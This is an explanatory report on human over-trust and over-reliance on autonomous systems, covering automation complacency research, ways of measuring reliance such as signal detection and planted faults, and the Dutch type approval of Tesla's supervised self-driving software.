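# Certifying and deploying autonomous systems that people may over-trust

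## What does it mean to over-trust an autonomous system?

An autonomous system makes decisions and acts on them without a person directing each step. Examples include an aircraft's autopilot, software that steers a car along a motorway, a missile battery that picks out targets, and an AI agent that does office work on a computer. These systems usually have an operator (a driver, pilot, soldier, clinician or software user) whose job is to watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. Regulators allow imperfect systems on the road or in hospitals partly because they expect the operator to catch mistakes.

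People often fail to catch an autonomous system's mistakes. They also do the opposite, switching off or ignoring a system that would have done better than they did. Psychologists and engineers have studied both failures for more than forty years, at first mostly in factories and cockpits. This section starts with their terms because the everyday word "trust" covers several things that regulators need to distinguish.

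### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later researchers still build on, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but still work by hand because switching it on takes too long, or may doubt it but leave it running because there is too much else to do.

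Over-trust is an operator's belief that a system is more capable or reliable than it is in the conditions at hand. Over-reliance is a behavior: accepting the system's output, or leaving the system unsupervised, when the operator should have checked or intervened. Under-reliance means rejecting or not using a system when it would have done better than the operator. Appropriate reliance means relying on the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, as far as the operator could tell.

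Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", and both terms are still common. They blamed false alarms for much of the disuse. Suppose a fault is present in one case in a thousand, and an alarm detects every fault but also sounds in 1% of normal cases. Operators will hear about ten false alarms for each true one and will soon stop listening. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the people who do the rest of it. This term is useful because "misuse" makes over-reliance sound like the operator's fault alone. Regulators use "foreseeable misuse" to mean use that goes against the instructions but that the maker could have predicted, and they may expect the maker to design against it.

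Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and a system's actual capability. Lee and See add the concept of specificity. Trust is specific if it differs between a system's functions and changes as conditions change. A driver with a single overall opinion of a car's software may be right on average and still over-trust the car in fog.

Researchers in human-computer interaction long aimed mainly to raise people's trust so that they would adopt new technology. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that now also has to deal with excessive trust. People still under-rely on automation, though. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Dietvorst and colleagues used the term "algorithm aversion" for a related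 tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

Two more terms describe how over-reliance comes about. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over contrary evidence or one's own checking. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. The resulting errors take two forms, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, set out:

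- In an omission error, the person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not notice, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground.
- In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong output. The UK Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system over substantial contrary evidence, and 736 of the people who ran its branches faced wrongful prosecution for embezzlement. (No AI was involved. Patriot missile crews who fired on friendly aircraft made the same type of error with deadlier equipment.)

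People who over-trust a system may stop monitoring it or may believe whatever its screen shows, and the remedies differ. Another alarm may help a crew that has stopped monitoring the system, but it does little for someone who already believes the screen.

### Why a more reliable system can be harder to supervise

Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, argued in four steps that a better system can require more from its operator.

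First, failures become rare. The operator sees few of them, so there is little to practise on and little reason to keep looking.

Monitoring then lapses. Bainbridge relied on laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people can keep watching a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators fill in a log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

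Operators also lose skill when they stop practising it. An expert who has spent years monitoring a system may handle the controls like a novice, overcorrecting and then having to correct again. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) describes a parallel in education, citing a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice but, once the AI was gone, did 17% worse than students who had never used it.

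Finally, operators take over late. Manual operators in the plants Bainbridge described would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly has no such preparation and acts on minimal information. The automation can make this worse by compensating for a growing fault, which hides the trend until it is too late to control. Something has usually gone wrong by the time of takeover, so the operator needs more skill than average but has less.

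Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also identified a problem that training cannot fix. If engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which decisions to reject.

These arguments drew on scattered studies. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) made the first direct measurement of how complacency affects performance, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions and missed some of them. For some participants, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it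 detected) stayed constantly high or constantly low. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of the malfunctions the routine missed than those with variable reliability.

This supports Bainbridge, but the experiment is not a clean test of whether better automation produces worse monitoring. It compared constant with changing reliability, and the constant group included people whose automation was constantly poor. Also, people monitored very well at every level of reliability when that was their only task, and lapsed only when other work competed for their attention. This suggests that a driver using a phone is in more danger than one who is only monitoring, although a 30-minute session cannot show what happens in the fourth hour of a motorway journey.

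Lee and See describe another experiment by the same three researchers that counts against using a questionnaire to identify poor monitors in advance. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacent attitudes detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

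### Two experiments with robots

Complacency takes time to develop. Two experiments with robots suggest that people can over-rely on a machine within minutes of meeting it.

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide each participant to a meeting room, and half of the participants saw it navigate badly on the way. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarms. As participants came out, the robot directed them away from the route they had entered by, contradicting a standard emergency exit sign. All 26 followed the robot. A column in *Communications of the ACM*, co-written by two of the researchers, reports that 95% of participants followed the robot or stood beside it, some even after a staff member had told them it was broken. Most said afterwards that they thought the robot knew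 more than they did, or that nobody would program it to lead people astray.

People in a university study may reasonably assume that the university will keep them safe, so the total probably overstates how many would follow the robot in a real fire. The more telling result is that participants had just seen the robot perform badly, and this made no difference to whether they followed it.

Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) tested a more everyday situation in *Piggybacking Robots*. They placed a robot outside a secure-access student dormitory and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Three of 16 people walking alone did so (19%), as did 10 of 14 groups (71%). When they disguised the robot as a food-delivery machine from a fictional start-up, 16 of 21 individuals let it in (76%). The samples are small, but differences this large are hard to attribute to chance.

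In a study by Booth and colleagues, seven of the eight individuals and six of the seven groups who identified the robot as a possible bomb threat opened the door for it anyway. Booth and colleagues define overtrust as an unfounded belief that the robot carries no risk and does not intend to deceive. That definition doesn't quite fit people who had thought of a bomb. Politeness or curiosity might explain their behavior as well as trust does. An observer can see that a person relied on a machine but has to infer why, and the right remedy may depend on the reason.

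### When rarely checking is rational

There is a serious objection to treating all this as error. If a system makes fewer mistakes than the person watching it, and watching costs attention that the person could use elsewhere, then leaving it mostly alone looks sensible. Let *p* be the chance that the system is wrong on a given occasion, *d* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the loss that catching it would prevent, and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worth making only when

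*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

As the system improves, its probability of error, *p*, falls and fewer checks are worth making, so a person who monitors less is responding correctly. The case for monitoring less is stronger if checking sometimes leads the person to override a correct output.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* derives the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and applies the result to earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient. This is evidence against complacency as the cause of their poor monitoring.

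The problem with the objection is that *p* is an average that includes all the easy hours, when the operator's attention makes no difference. The operator is there for the hours when the system has failed without an alert and nobody else will notice, and the outcome then depends on *d*. Safety depends on how often the system fails and the operator also misses the failure.

Over-trust can make a more reliable system more dangerous to use, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and an alert supervisor catches nine in ten, so one error gets through every 100,000 hours. The maker then improves the system fivefold, to one error in 50,000 hours. The supervisor, who now hardly ever sees a failure, catches only one in ten. An error then gets through about every 56,000 hours, nearly twice as often as before the improvement.

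The objection is partly right. If a person working alone would make such an error every 20,000 hours, both versions are safer than the person, and banning either would be perverse. Someone who rarely checks the system may also be acting reasonably from their own point of view, although a driver deciding how often to check tends to ignore the pedestrian's share of *L*. But an authority that approved the improved system on the assumption that supervisors would still catch nine errors in ten has overestimated its safety, because they now catch fewer.

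### What a regulator certifies

Autonomous systems differ in how much their operators are meant to do. For cars, SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines a standard scale with six levels of driving automation.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or briefly assists | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving |
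| 2 (partial) | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road, ready to take over at any moment |
| 3 | Drives, in certain conditions | Take over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives, in certain conditions | Nothing while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Nothing |

At Level 2, the machine handles nearly all the moment-to-moment control and the person has to supervise all of it. This is the closest any level comes to the job that Bainbridge thought people could not do. Level 3 lets the driver look away, but the driver may then take over too late.

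A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and tasks for which its makers designed it. The level does not specify this domain. People who over-trust a system often fail to notice where this domain ends. A driver whose car has behaved perfectly for a thousand motorway miles has good evidence about how it handles motorways, but almost none about how it handles a junction with crossing traffic.

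*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations. The European Union's type approval for cars fits this description, because an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The United States uses self-certification, in which the maker declares that its vehicles comply and the authorities enforce compliance afterwards through investigations and recalls. Under type approval, an authority can demand evidence about drivers before the first sale, but it has to predict how they will behave after months of ownership. American authorities can observe how real drivers behave, but some of those drivers may have crashed by then.

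The safety question concerns the system and its operator together. In the weeks before the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, Jon McNeill, then the company's president, tried the system. According to Kahn and colleagues, he wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in messages and calls. The driver who died had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Engineers testing the software alone might have found the problem with the trailer, and an examiner testing the driver alone might have passed him, but neither test would measure how often a driver who has grown used to the software looks up in time.

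That figure can also change after approval. Kahn and colleagues note that drivers often learn their cars' capabilities ad hoc, sometimes from an over-the-air software update that comes with written notes but no exam.

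## How can reliance be measured?

An authority that approves a system on the assumption that its operators will catch nine errors in ten needs a way to check that figure. It can ask operators how much they trust the system, count how often they accept or override its outputs, record where they look and how quickly they take over, or collect logs from everyday use. Each method leaves something out, and researchers have not agreed on a standard one. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) screened 729 search results and found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice from people's behavior. These experiments used three different definitions of appropriate reliance.

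### Asking people how much they trust a system

Questionnaires are the cheapest option. In the best known, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, people rate how much they agree with general statements about a system, such as that it is reliable or deceptive. The Trust Of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) gives two scores, one for how well people think they understand the system and one for how well they think it performs. Comparing the two helps identify possible over-trust, because an operator who rates the performance highly but reports understanding very little may be trusting the system without good reason.

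Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* that a single overall rating can't show whether trust is calibrated, because calibration is a relation between trust and what the system actually did. They had 418 people in the UK each look at 15 AI assessments of skin lesions and rate how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was likely to be. Participants could hardly tell the three apart, and their ratings came no closer to the AI's real performance over the 15 cases.

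It is also unclear what counts as a high score. Beltrão and colleagues tried to find cut-offs for a different questionnaire by having 938 people also pick a plain description of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". They treat the top answer as a possible sign of over-trust. But complete trust in a pocket calculator is well placed, so no score is too high until someone has measured the machine. (The respondents hadn't used the systems in question, either. They had watched a short video about face recognition.)

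Stated trust predicts behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how far they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings account for about 18% of the variation. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey, notes mismatches between ratings and behaviour in several studies. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), drivers' ratings and behaviour also followed different patterns. Timing may explain some of the gap, because drivers gave the ratings after each scenario and the researchers recorded behaviour during it.

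Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that researchers often measure both trust and reliance by counting how often people agree with the AI, which makes the literature harder to interpret. Even a questionnaire that predicted agreement perfectly would not be enough for a regulator, because an operator who trusts a system and therefore accepts everything it does also accepts its mistakes.

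### Counting acceptances and overrides

To measure reliance directly, researchers count what operators do with right and wrong outputs separately. This gives two rates:

over-reliance rate = P(operator accepts | system is wrong)

under-reliance rate = P(operator rejects | system is right)

The bar means "given that". Accepting can consist of doing nothing, as when a driver leaves the car's steering alone. An examiner needs both rates because an operator can easily bring over-reliance to zero by rejecting everything, or under-reliance to zero by accepting everything.

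The over-reliance rate can be high even when people make decisions one at a time with the evidence in front of them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants correctly overrode wrong AI advice in 40.0% of trials, and in 37.7% when the AI also explained its advice, which is not a meaningful difference.

Both rates can be calculated only if somebody knows the right answer. For a skin lesion, a laboratory test can provide that answer. Benk and Sokol describe a hiker in a storm whose app correctly recommends the shorter of two paths. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter on the way, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The app answered its question correctly, but that doesn't establish whether the hiker relied on it appropriately. Much of the advice people now take from AI is like this, and the two rates may have no agreed value for it.

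### Two operators and a cost ratio

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Operator A accepts all of them. Operator B checks them and rejects 30 of the wrong ones and 60 of the right ones.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Right outputs rejected | 0 of 950 | 60 of 950 |
| Over-reliance rate | 100% | 40% |
| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 6.3% |
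| Total errors | 50 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 92% |

A makes fewer errors without doing any work, so ranking by accuracy would put A first. Accuracy is the most common measure in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed (16 of the 22 report it).

Whether A is really the better operator depends on what the errors cost. Let *M* be the cost of accepting a wrong output and *R* the cost of rejecting a right one. A's errors cost 50*M* and B's cost 20*M* + 60*R*. B is preferable only if

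20*M* + 60*R* < 50*M*, which simplifies to *M* > 2*R*.

So B is worth having if a missed error costs more than twice as much as a needless rejection. That is probably true if the outputs are cancer diagnoses and a rejection means a second look at the scan. It is probably false if they are suggested replies to routine emails. (B's time also costs something, which makes the real threshold somewhat higher.)

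The threshold also depends on how accurate the system is. Suppose the maker improves the system so that only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, while B's skill stays the same and B still catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 6.3% of the right ones. B now catches 6 errors and wrongly rejects about 63 correct recommendations, so a missed error has to be more than ten times as bad as a needless rejection before B is preferable to A.

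A pass mark such as "operators must catch 60% of errors" therefore means little by itself. Whoever sets it must state the cost ratio behind it and the error rate of the system it applies to. Otherwise an approval authority could require a level of vigilance that does more harm than good, or accept one far too low for the stakes.

### Can't tell, or won't override?

An operator may miss an error because it looks just like a correct output, or because it looks a bit suspicious but not suspicious enough to act on. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people pick out signals from noise, separates the two. Here the signal is a wrong output and the response is a rejection. The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong outputs that the operator rejects, which is one minus the over-reliance rate. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of right outputs that the operator rejects, which is the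 under-reliance rate. The theory turns these into two numbers:

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the operator's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and zero means no ability. The criterion is how much evidence the operator wants before rejecting an output, and a positive value means the operator leans towards accepting. Operator B has a *d′* of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.6, so B can tell wrong outputs from right ones fairly well but leans towards accepting them.

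The formula breaks down for Operator A because *z*(0) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), which models the checking of AI drafts in this way, recommends a standard correction that adds half a case to each count. Because there are so many more right outputs than wrong ones, the correction gives A a *d′* of about 0.9, which would suggest a modest ability to spot errors even though A never looked for them. Peh and colleagues advise estimating sensitivity across several tasks, and an examiner should also want to see the raw counts.

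The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An operator with low sensitivity may need training or a better display. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) further divides the monitoring task into whether the relevant cues are available to the person in time and whether the person notices them. If the screen never showed the evidence, a high over-reliance rate is due to the screen, not the operator. An operator who has good sensitivity but rarely rejects anything may have a different problem, such as a boss who complains about delays. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that these two kinds of operator can get the same overall score. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar separation. They measure how far people fall short of a perfectly rational decision-maker on the same task, then split that shortfall into the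 part caused by following the AI too much or too little and the part caused by failing to tell the cases apart.

Signal detection theory also has an answer to how readily an operator ought to reject. If correct decisions carry no extra reward, the operator should reject only when the evidence is at least β* times more likely to come from a wrong output than from a right one, where

β* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × (*R* / *M*).

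In the example, 950 outputs are right and 50 are wrong, so with equal costs β* is 19. If the system were wrong once in 10,000 times, β* would be 9,999. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to advice-taking and finds that leaning towards accepting advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. Rejecting very few outputs may therefore be the right response to a very accurate system, unless a missed error costs so much that *M* lowers the threshold.

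### Did the advice change anything?

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) identifies a problem with the two rates. If a doctor and an AI both wrongly think a tumour is harmless, the over-reliance rate counts this against the doctor, even if the doctor would have made the same mistake without the AI.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. They count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ:

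- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person sticks to their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

For a yes-or-no question, one minus relative self-reliance is the over-reliance rate among cases the person would have got right alone. One minus relative AI reliance is the under-reliance rate among cases they would have got wrong alone.

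One experiment measured reliance by asking 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. The 16 reviews were chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. Participants who saw only the AI's advice resisted wrong advice 72% of the time but switched to correct advice only 30% of the time, so under-reliance was the bigger problem. A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. This group switched to correct advice 39% of the time (a difference on the border of statistical significance) and resisted wrong advice about as well as the first group. Average trust, on a seven-point scale, was 4.45 in the first group and 4.40 in the second, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the change.

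Schemmer and colleagues set no universal pass mark, because the right level depends on the task. For their own experiment, they required the person and the AI together to do better than either alone, which neither group achieved.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which this step reduced over-reliance, so using it in certification may make people more careful than they would be at work. The method also doesn't fit drivers or pilots, who supervise a continuous process and have no first answer to record.

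Results from different studies are also hard to compare for a more basic reason, which is that the studies define over-reliance differently. A case where the person's first decision, the AI's advice and the final decision are all wrong counts as over-reliance under the traditional definition, but Schemmer and colleagues leave it out. Another definition includes "beneficial over-reliance", where people drop a wrong answer in favour of the AI's right one, which most people would call appropriate. Until researchers settle on one scheme, a regulator would do better to ask for the raw counts of all eight combinations (first decision, advice and final decision, each right or wrong) and calculate the rates it needs.

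A regulator would also want different participants. Twenty of the 22 studies used laypeople or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. These studies provide little evidence of how an intensive-care nurse behaves in the third year of using the same alarm system.

### Eyes, takeovers and logs

Operators who continuously supervise a machine give few answers that researchers can count, so researchers look for other signs of attention. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), which covers autonomous shipping, lists the usual measures: questionnaires about trust and situational awareness, records of behaviour and performance, and monitoring of the brain's electrical activity and blood oxygen.

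Cameras that track gaze are more practical in a car, and regulators can limit how long a driver may look away. But drivers can keep their eyes on the road while thinking about something else. Takeover time, the delay between a system's request and the operator's response, is a more direct measure of whether the operator is ready to step in. But it can't be measured when the system fails without detecting the failure, because the system then makes no request. A fast takeover can also be a bad one, like the overcorrections that Bainbridge described in experts out of practice.

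Field logs record real people doing real work, often over millions of hours, which no experiment can match. But they don't show whether people were right to rely on the machine or override it. A log shows that a driver took over at a junction, but not whether the car would have managed. It also omits errors that nobody noticed and that happened to do no harm. Operator A, who accepts everything, would produce the same log of 1,000 acceptances as a careful operator whose machine happened to be right 1,000 times.

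Some engineers want to estimate trust continuously so that a system can react in time. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, tests showing people supporting explanations only when their trust is low. In *CRIDIT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that keeps two running scores between 0 and 1, one for how trustworthy the system is and one for how much the user trusts it. It flags over-trust when the user's trust score exceeds the system's trustworthiness score by more than a set margin, between 0.06 and 0.08 depending on the task. The trust score depends mostly on whether the user accepts each answer (about 85% of the weight) and partly on the user's ratings.

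Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks, over 144 steps, while a hidden observer sometimes made it perform worse. After 16 of the 25 drops in quality, the user's score did not change. This looks like complacency, but the scoring is too crude to be sure. The observer set the machine's score by judgement, and the designers chose the weights by trial and error. Every session opened in "under-trust" because the machine's score started at 0.925, a general benchmark result unrelated to the task. Ding and colleagues acknowledge these faults and present the chatbot as a testbed. A certifier couldn't use its scores yet, and a better formula for the user's score would not fix that while the machine's score starts from the wrong number.

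### Planting faults

When there is no record of which outputs were wrong, the most direct way to measure over-reliance is to plant errors. The examiner puts known faults into the system's output and uses the share that the operator misses as the over-reliance rate.

Peh and colleagues do this in a commercial test of how well people work with AI, which their institute is developing. In one type of question, the candidate checks a draft the AI has written. They first told the model to include falsehoods, but it refused, so a program now inserts them after the model replies. They also include statements that are true but surprising. A candidate who flags everything odd would catch every planted error and still fail, because candidates must also leave correct content alone. They have tried the marking only on simulated candidates, so nobody knows yet whether the scores predict how people do at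 work.

How many faults does a test need? Suppose an operator's true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent. The chance of missing none of *n* faults is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the operator does miss none, a high value of *p* becomes hard to believe. The usual standard, 95% confidence, rules out any *p* that would have produced a clean sheet less than 5% of the time. The upper bound is the value for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

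*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

To show with 95% confidence that an operator misses fewer than 10% of faults, the test needs at least 29 faults, and the operator has to catch all of them. An operator who misses 10% of faults has a 0.9ⁿ chance of catching n in a row, which is 0.052 for 28 faults and 0.047 for 29.

The rule of three approximates the upper bound as 3/*n*. Taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3. For 29 trials, the rule gives 10.3%, against an exact 9.8%.

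| Faults planted | Faults missed | Miss rate could still be as high as (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 45% |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 29 | 0 | just under 10% |
| 59 | 0 | just under 5% |
| 299 | 0 | just under 1% |

Peh and colleagues use the same arithmetic to decide how many times to run an AI alone on a test question before concluding that it can't pass unaided. They admit that their screening uses five runs, which is enough for only the first row of the table. Small tests of human operators have the same problem. A driver who catches all ten planted faults in a demonstration could still miss one in four over the long run.

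Manufacturers have their own reason to dislike short tests, because a test that allows no misses fails many good operators. An operator who misses only 5% of faults has a 23% chance of catching all 29 in a test, and one who misses 1% still fails about a quarter of the time. A longer test can allow a miss, since 46 trials with one miss also show a miss rate below 10%.

The assumption that trials are independent is the one most likely to be wrong. Testers who run twenty-nine trials with one driver may learn a good deal about that driver but almost nothing about the next one. An operator who has just caught a planted fault also knows there are faults to find, which makes the next one easier to catch.

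### The trouble with rare failures

The main threat to any seeded test is that people are worse at catching rare faults. Real faults in a good system are rare, but an examiner who must fit 29 seeded faults into a day has to make them common.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) shows the effect in people who label data for AI systems. When targets were rarer, people missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of the items. Pooling several people's judgements usually reduced the misses, but not in that condition. If each person is more likely than not to miss a target, a majority vote is even more likely to miss it. Adding reviewers may therefore not reduce misses in the cases where a regulator would most want it to.

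A ten percent rate of wrong outputs is very high for a certified system. Signal detection theory also predicts that operators will miss a larger share of wrong outputs as these get rarer, because the optimal decision threshold, β*, rises and a sensible operator demands more evidence before rejecting an output. Boredom adds further misses. The miss rate in a test with many planted faults is therefore probably lower than the rate in service, so an authority should give a bad result more weight than a good one.

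Making planted faults as rare as real ones means the test needs many more outputs. An examiner who plants 29 faults needs 290 outputs if 10% of them contain a fault, and 29,000 if 0.1% do. If the system fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, waiting for 29 natural failures takes 290,000 hours, or 33 years of continuous operation.

One partial remedy is a long trial with many people and very few faults. If 300 people use a system for a month and the examiner plants one fault for each of them near the end, the trial yields 300 separate observations of people who have had time to grow complacent and have had no earlier fault to make them more alert. If nobody misses the fault, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate. For a car, though, the examiner has to plant the fault on a test track or in a simulator, where people know they are safe.

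Another way to measure reliance is the covert probe, a fault planted in ordinary work. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The screener can't tell a probe from a real threat until they respond. Probes suit work where someone can stop a mistake before it does harm, such as reading scans or approving payments, but they are far too dangerous for a car in traffic. They also change what they measure, because staff who know about the probes will look harder. That is fine if the employer keeps using probes, because the extra alertness will continue. If the employer drops them after certification, the measured miss rate no longer applies.

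Field data avoids both problems, but it arrives late and covers only the failures that are discovered. The rule of three works here too. If a fleet drives three million hours without a certain kind of crash, the true rate is probably below one per million hours for that system with those drivers. This figure reflects whatever complacency the drivers had developed, which no laboratory test is sure to reproduce. But it applies only to the software running at the time, so the count of hours restarts after a major update.

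## How do vehicle regulators assess driver reliance?

European vehicle authorities collect most of their evidence about drivers before the first sale, through type approval, while the American regulator collects it afterwards by investigating crashes, and presses makers to recall cars. In 2026 both were examining Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns in cities and on motorways. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road throughout.

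### What Regulation 171 requires

Level 2 systems in Europe come under UN Regulation No 171, which calls them driver control assistance systems and requires makers to design against over-reliance. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged. If not, it must prompt the driver to look at the road or take hold of the wheel, and escalate if the driver ignores the prompt. The maker must guard against foreseeable misuse, tell drivers what the system can't do, and avoid exaggerating its abilities. The maker must also report on how the system performs on the road, normally once a year.

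An examiner can check most of this with a stopwatch and a copy of the manual. But the regulation sets no limit on how often drivers may miss the system's errors, so a car can pass without anyone measuring how often they do.

Governments are also loosening the rules. By mid-2026 an authority could already approve a system that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on a motorway. A further set of amendments, the 02 series, will expand what these systems may do. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, objects to hands-off driving and to cars that start manoeuvres without the driver prompting them. It says FSD seems to go beyond what even the 02 series will allow.

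Tesla could still apply because EU law allows exemptions for new technology. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, describes the procedure. The maker has to show that its system is at least as safe as the current rules require. One country's authority can then grant a provisional approval, which other member states may recognise. Finally, a committee of all the member states votes on whether to authorise the system across the EU. Authorisation requires the support of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population.

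Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard of evidence named after the exemption clause, lists what the company asked for:

| What Regulation 171 restricts | What Tesla requested |
|---|---|
| Manoeuvres that the car starts itself, and driving without hands-on requests | Both, on all roads, as long as the car can monitor the driver visually |
| Starting a manoeuvre while the driver appears disengaged | Permission to go ahead whatever the detected state of the driver |
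| Sideways acceleration | Permission to exceed the limit |
| Driving faster than the detected speed limit | Permission in certain cases, to match the surrounding traffic |

Tesla argues that many of the regulation's restrictions make such a system less useful and less comfortable, so people don't adopt something that would make them safer. This argument about under-reliance deserves an answer, because if FSD does prevent crashes, more people will die if a rule annoys drivers into switching it off.

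The request about disengaged drivers is harder to defend. Tesla supports it with data on 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America in late 2025. The car had prompted the driver to look up or hold the wheel in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of them, which Tesla takes as a sign of high attentiveness. But that 2.5% is about 13 million lane changes made shortly after the car had detected a problem with the driver's attention or grip. The other 97.5% are evidence of attentive drivers only if the monitoring system detects inattention when it occurs.

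### What the Dutch authority tested

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in the EU to approve Tesla's FSD. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, describes more than 18 months of work. RDW tested FSD for over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather, and completed more than 1,000 test runs. It also used data from 1.8 million km that FSD had driven in Europe, compared test cars running FSD with recent Teslas that lacked it, and had its own data experts review Tesla's statistics.

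RDW examined the machine seriously, and it also considered the driver, at least by looking at the monitoring system. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel. A driver who stays inattentive gets a series of warnings and eventually loses access to FSD temporarily. RDW's case for the system's safety depends on this "continuous and strict monitoring".

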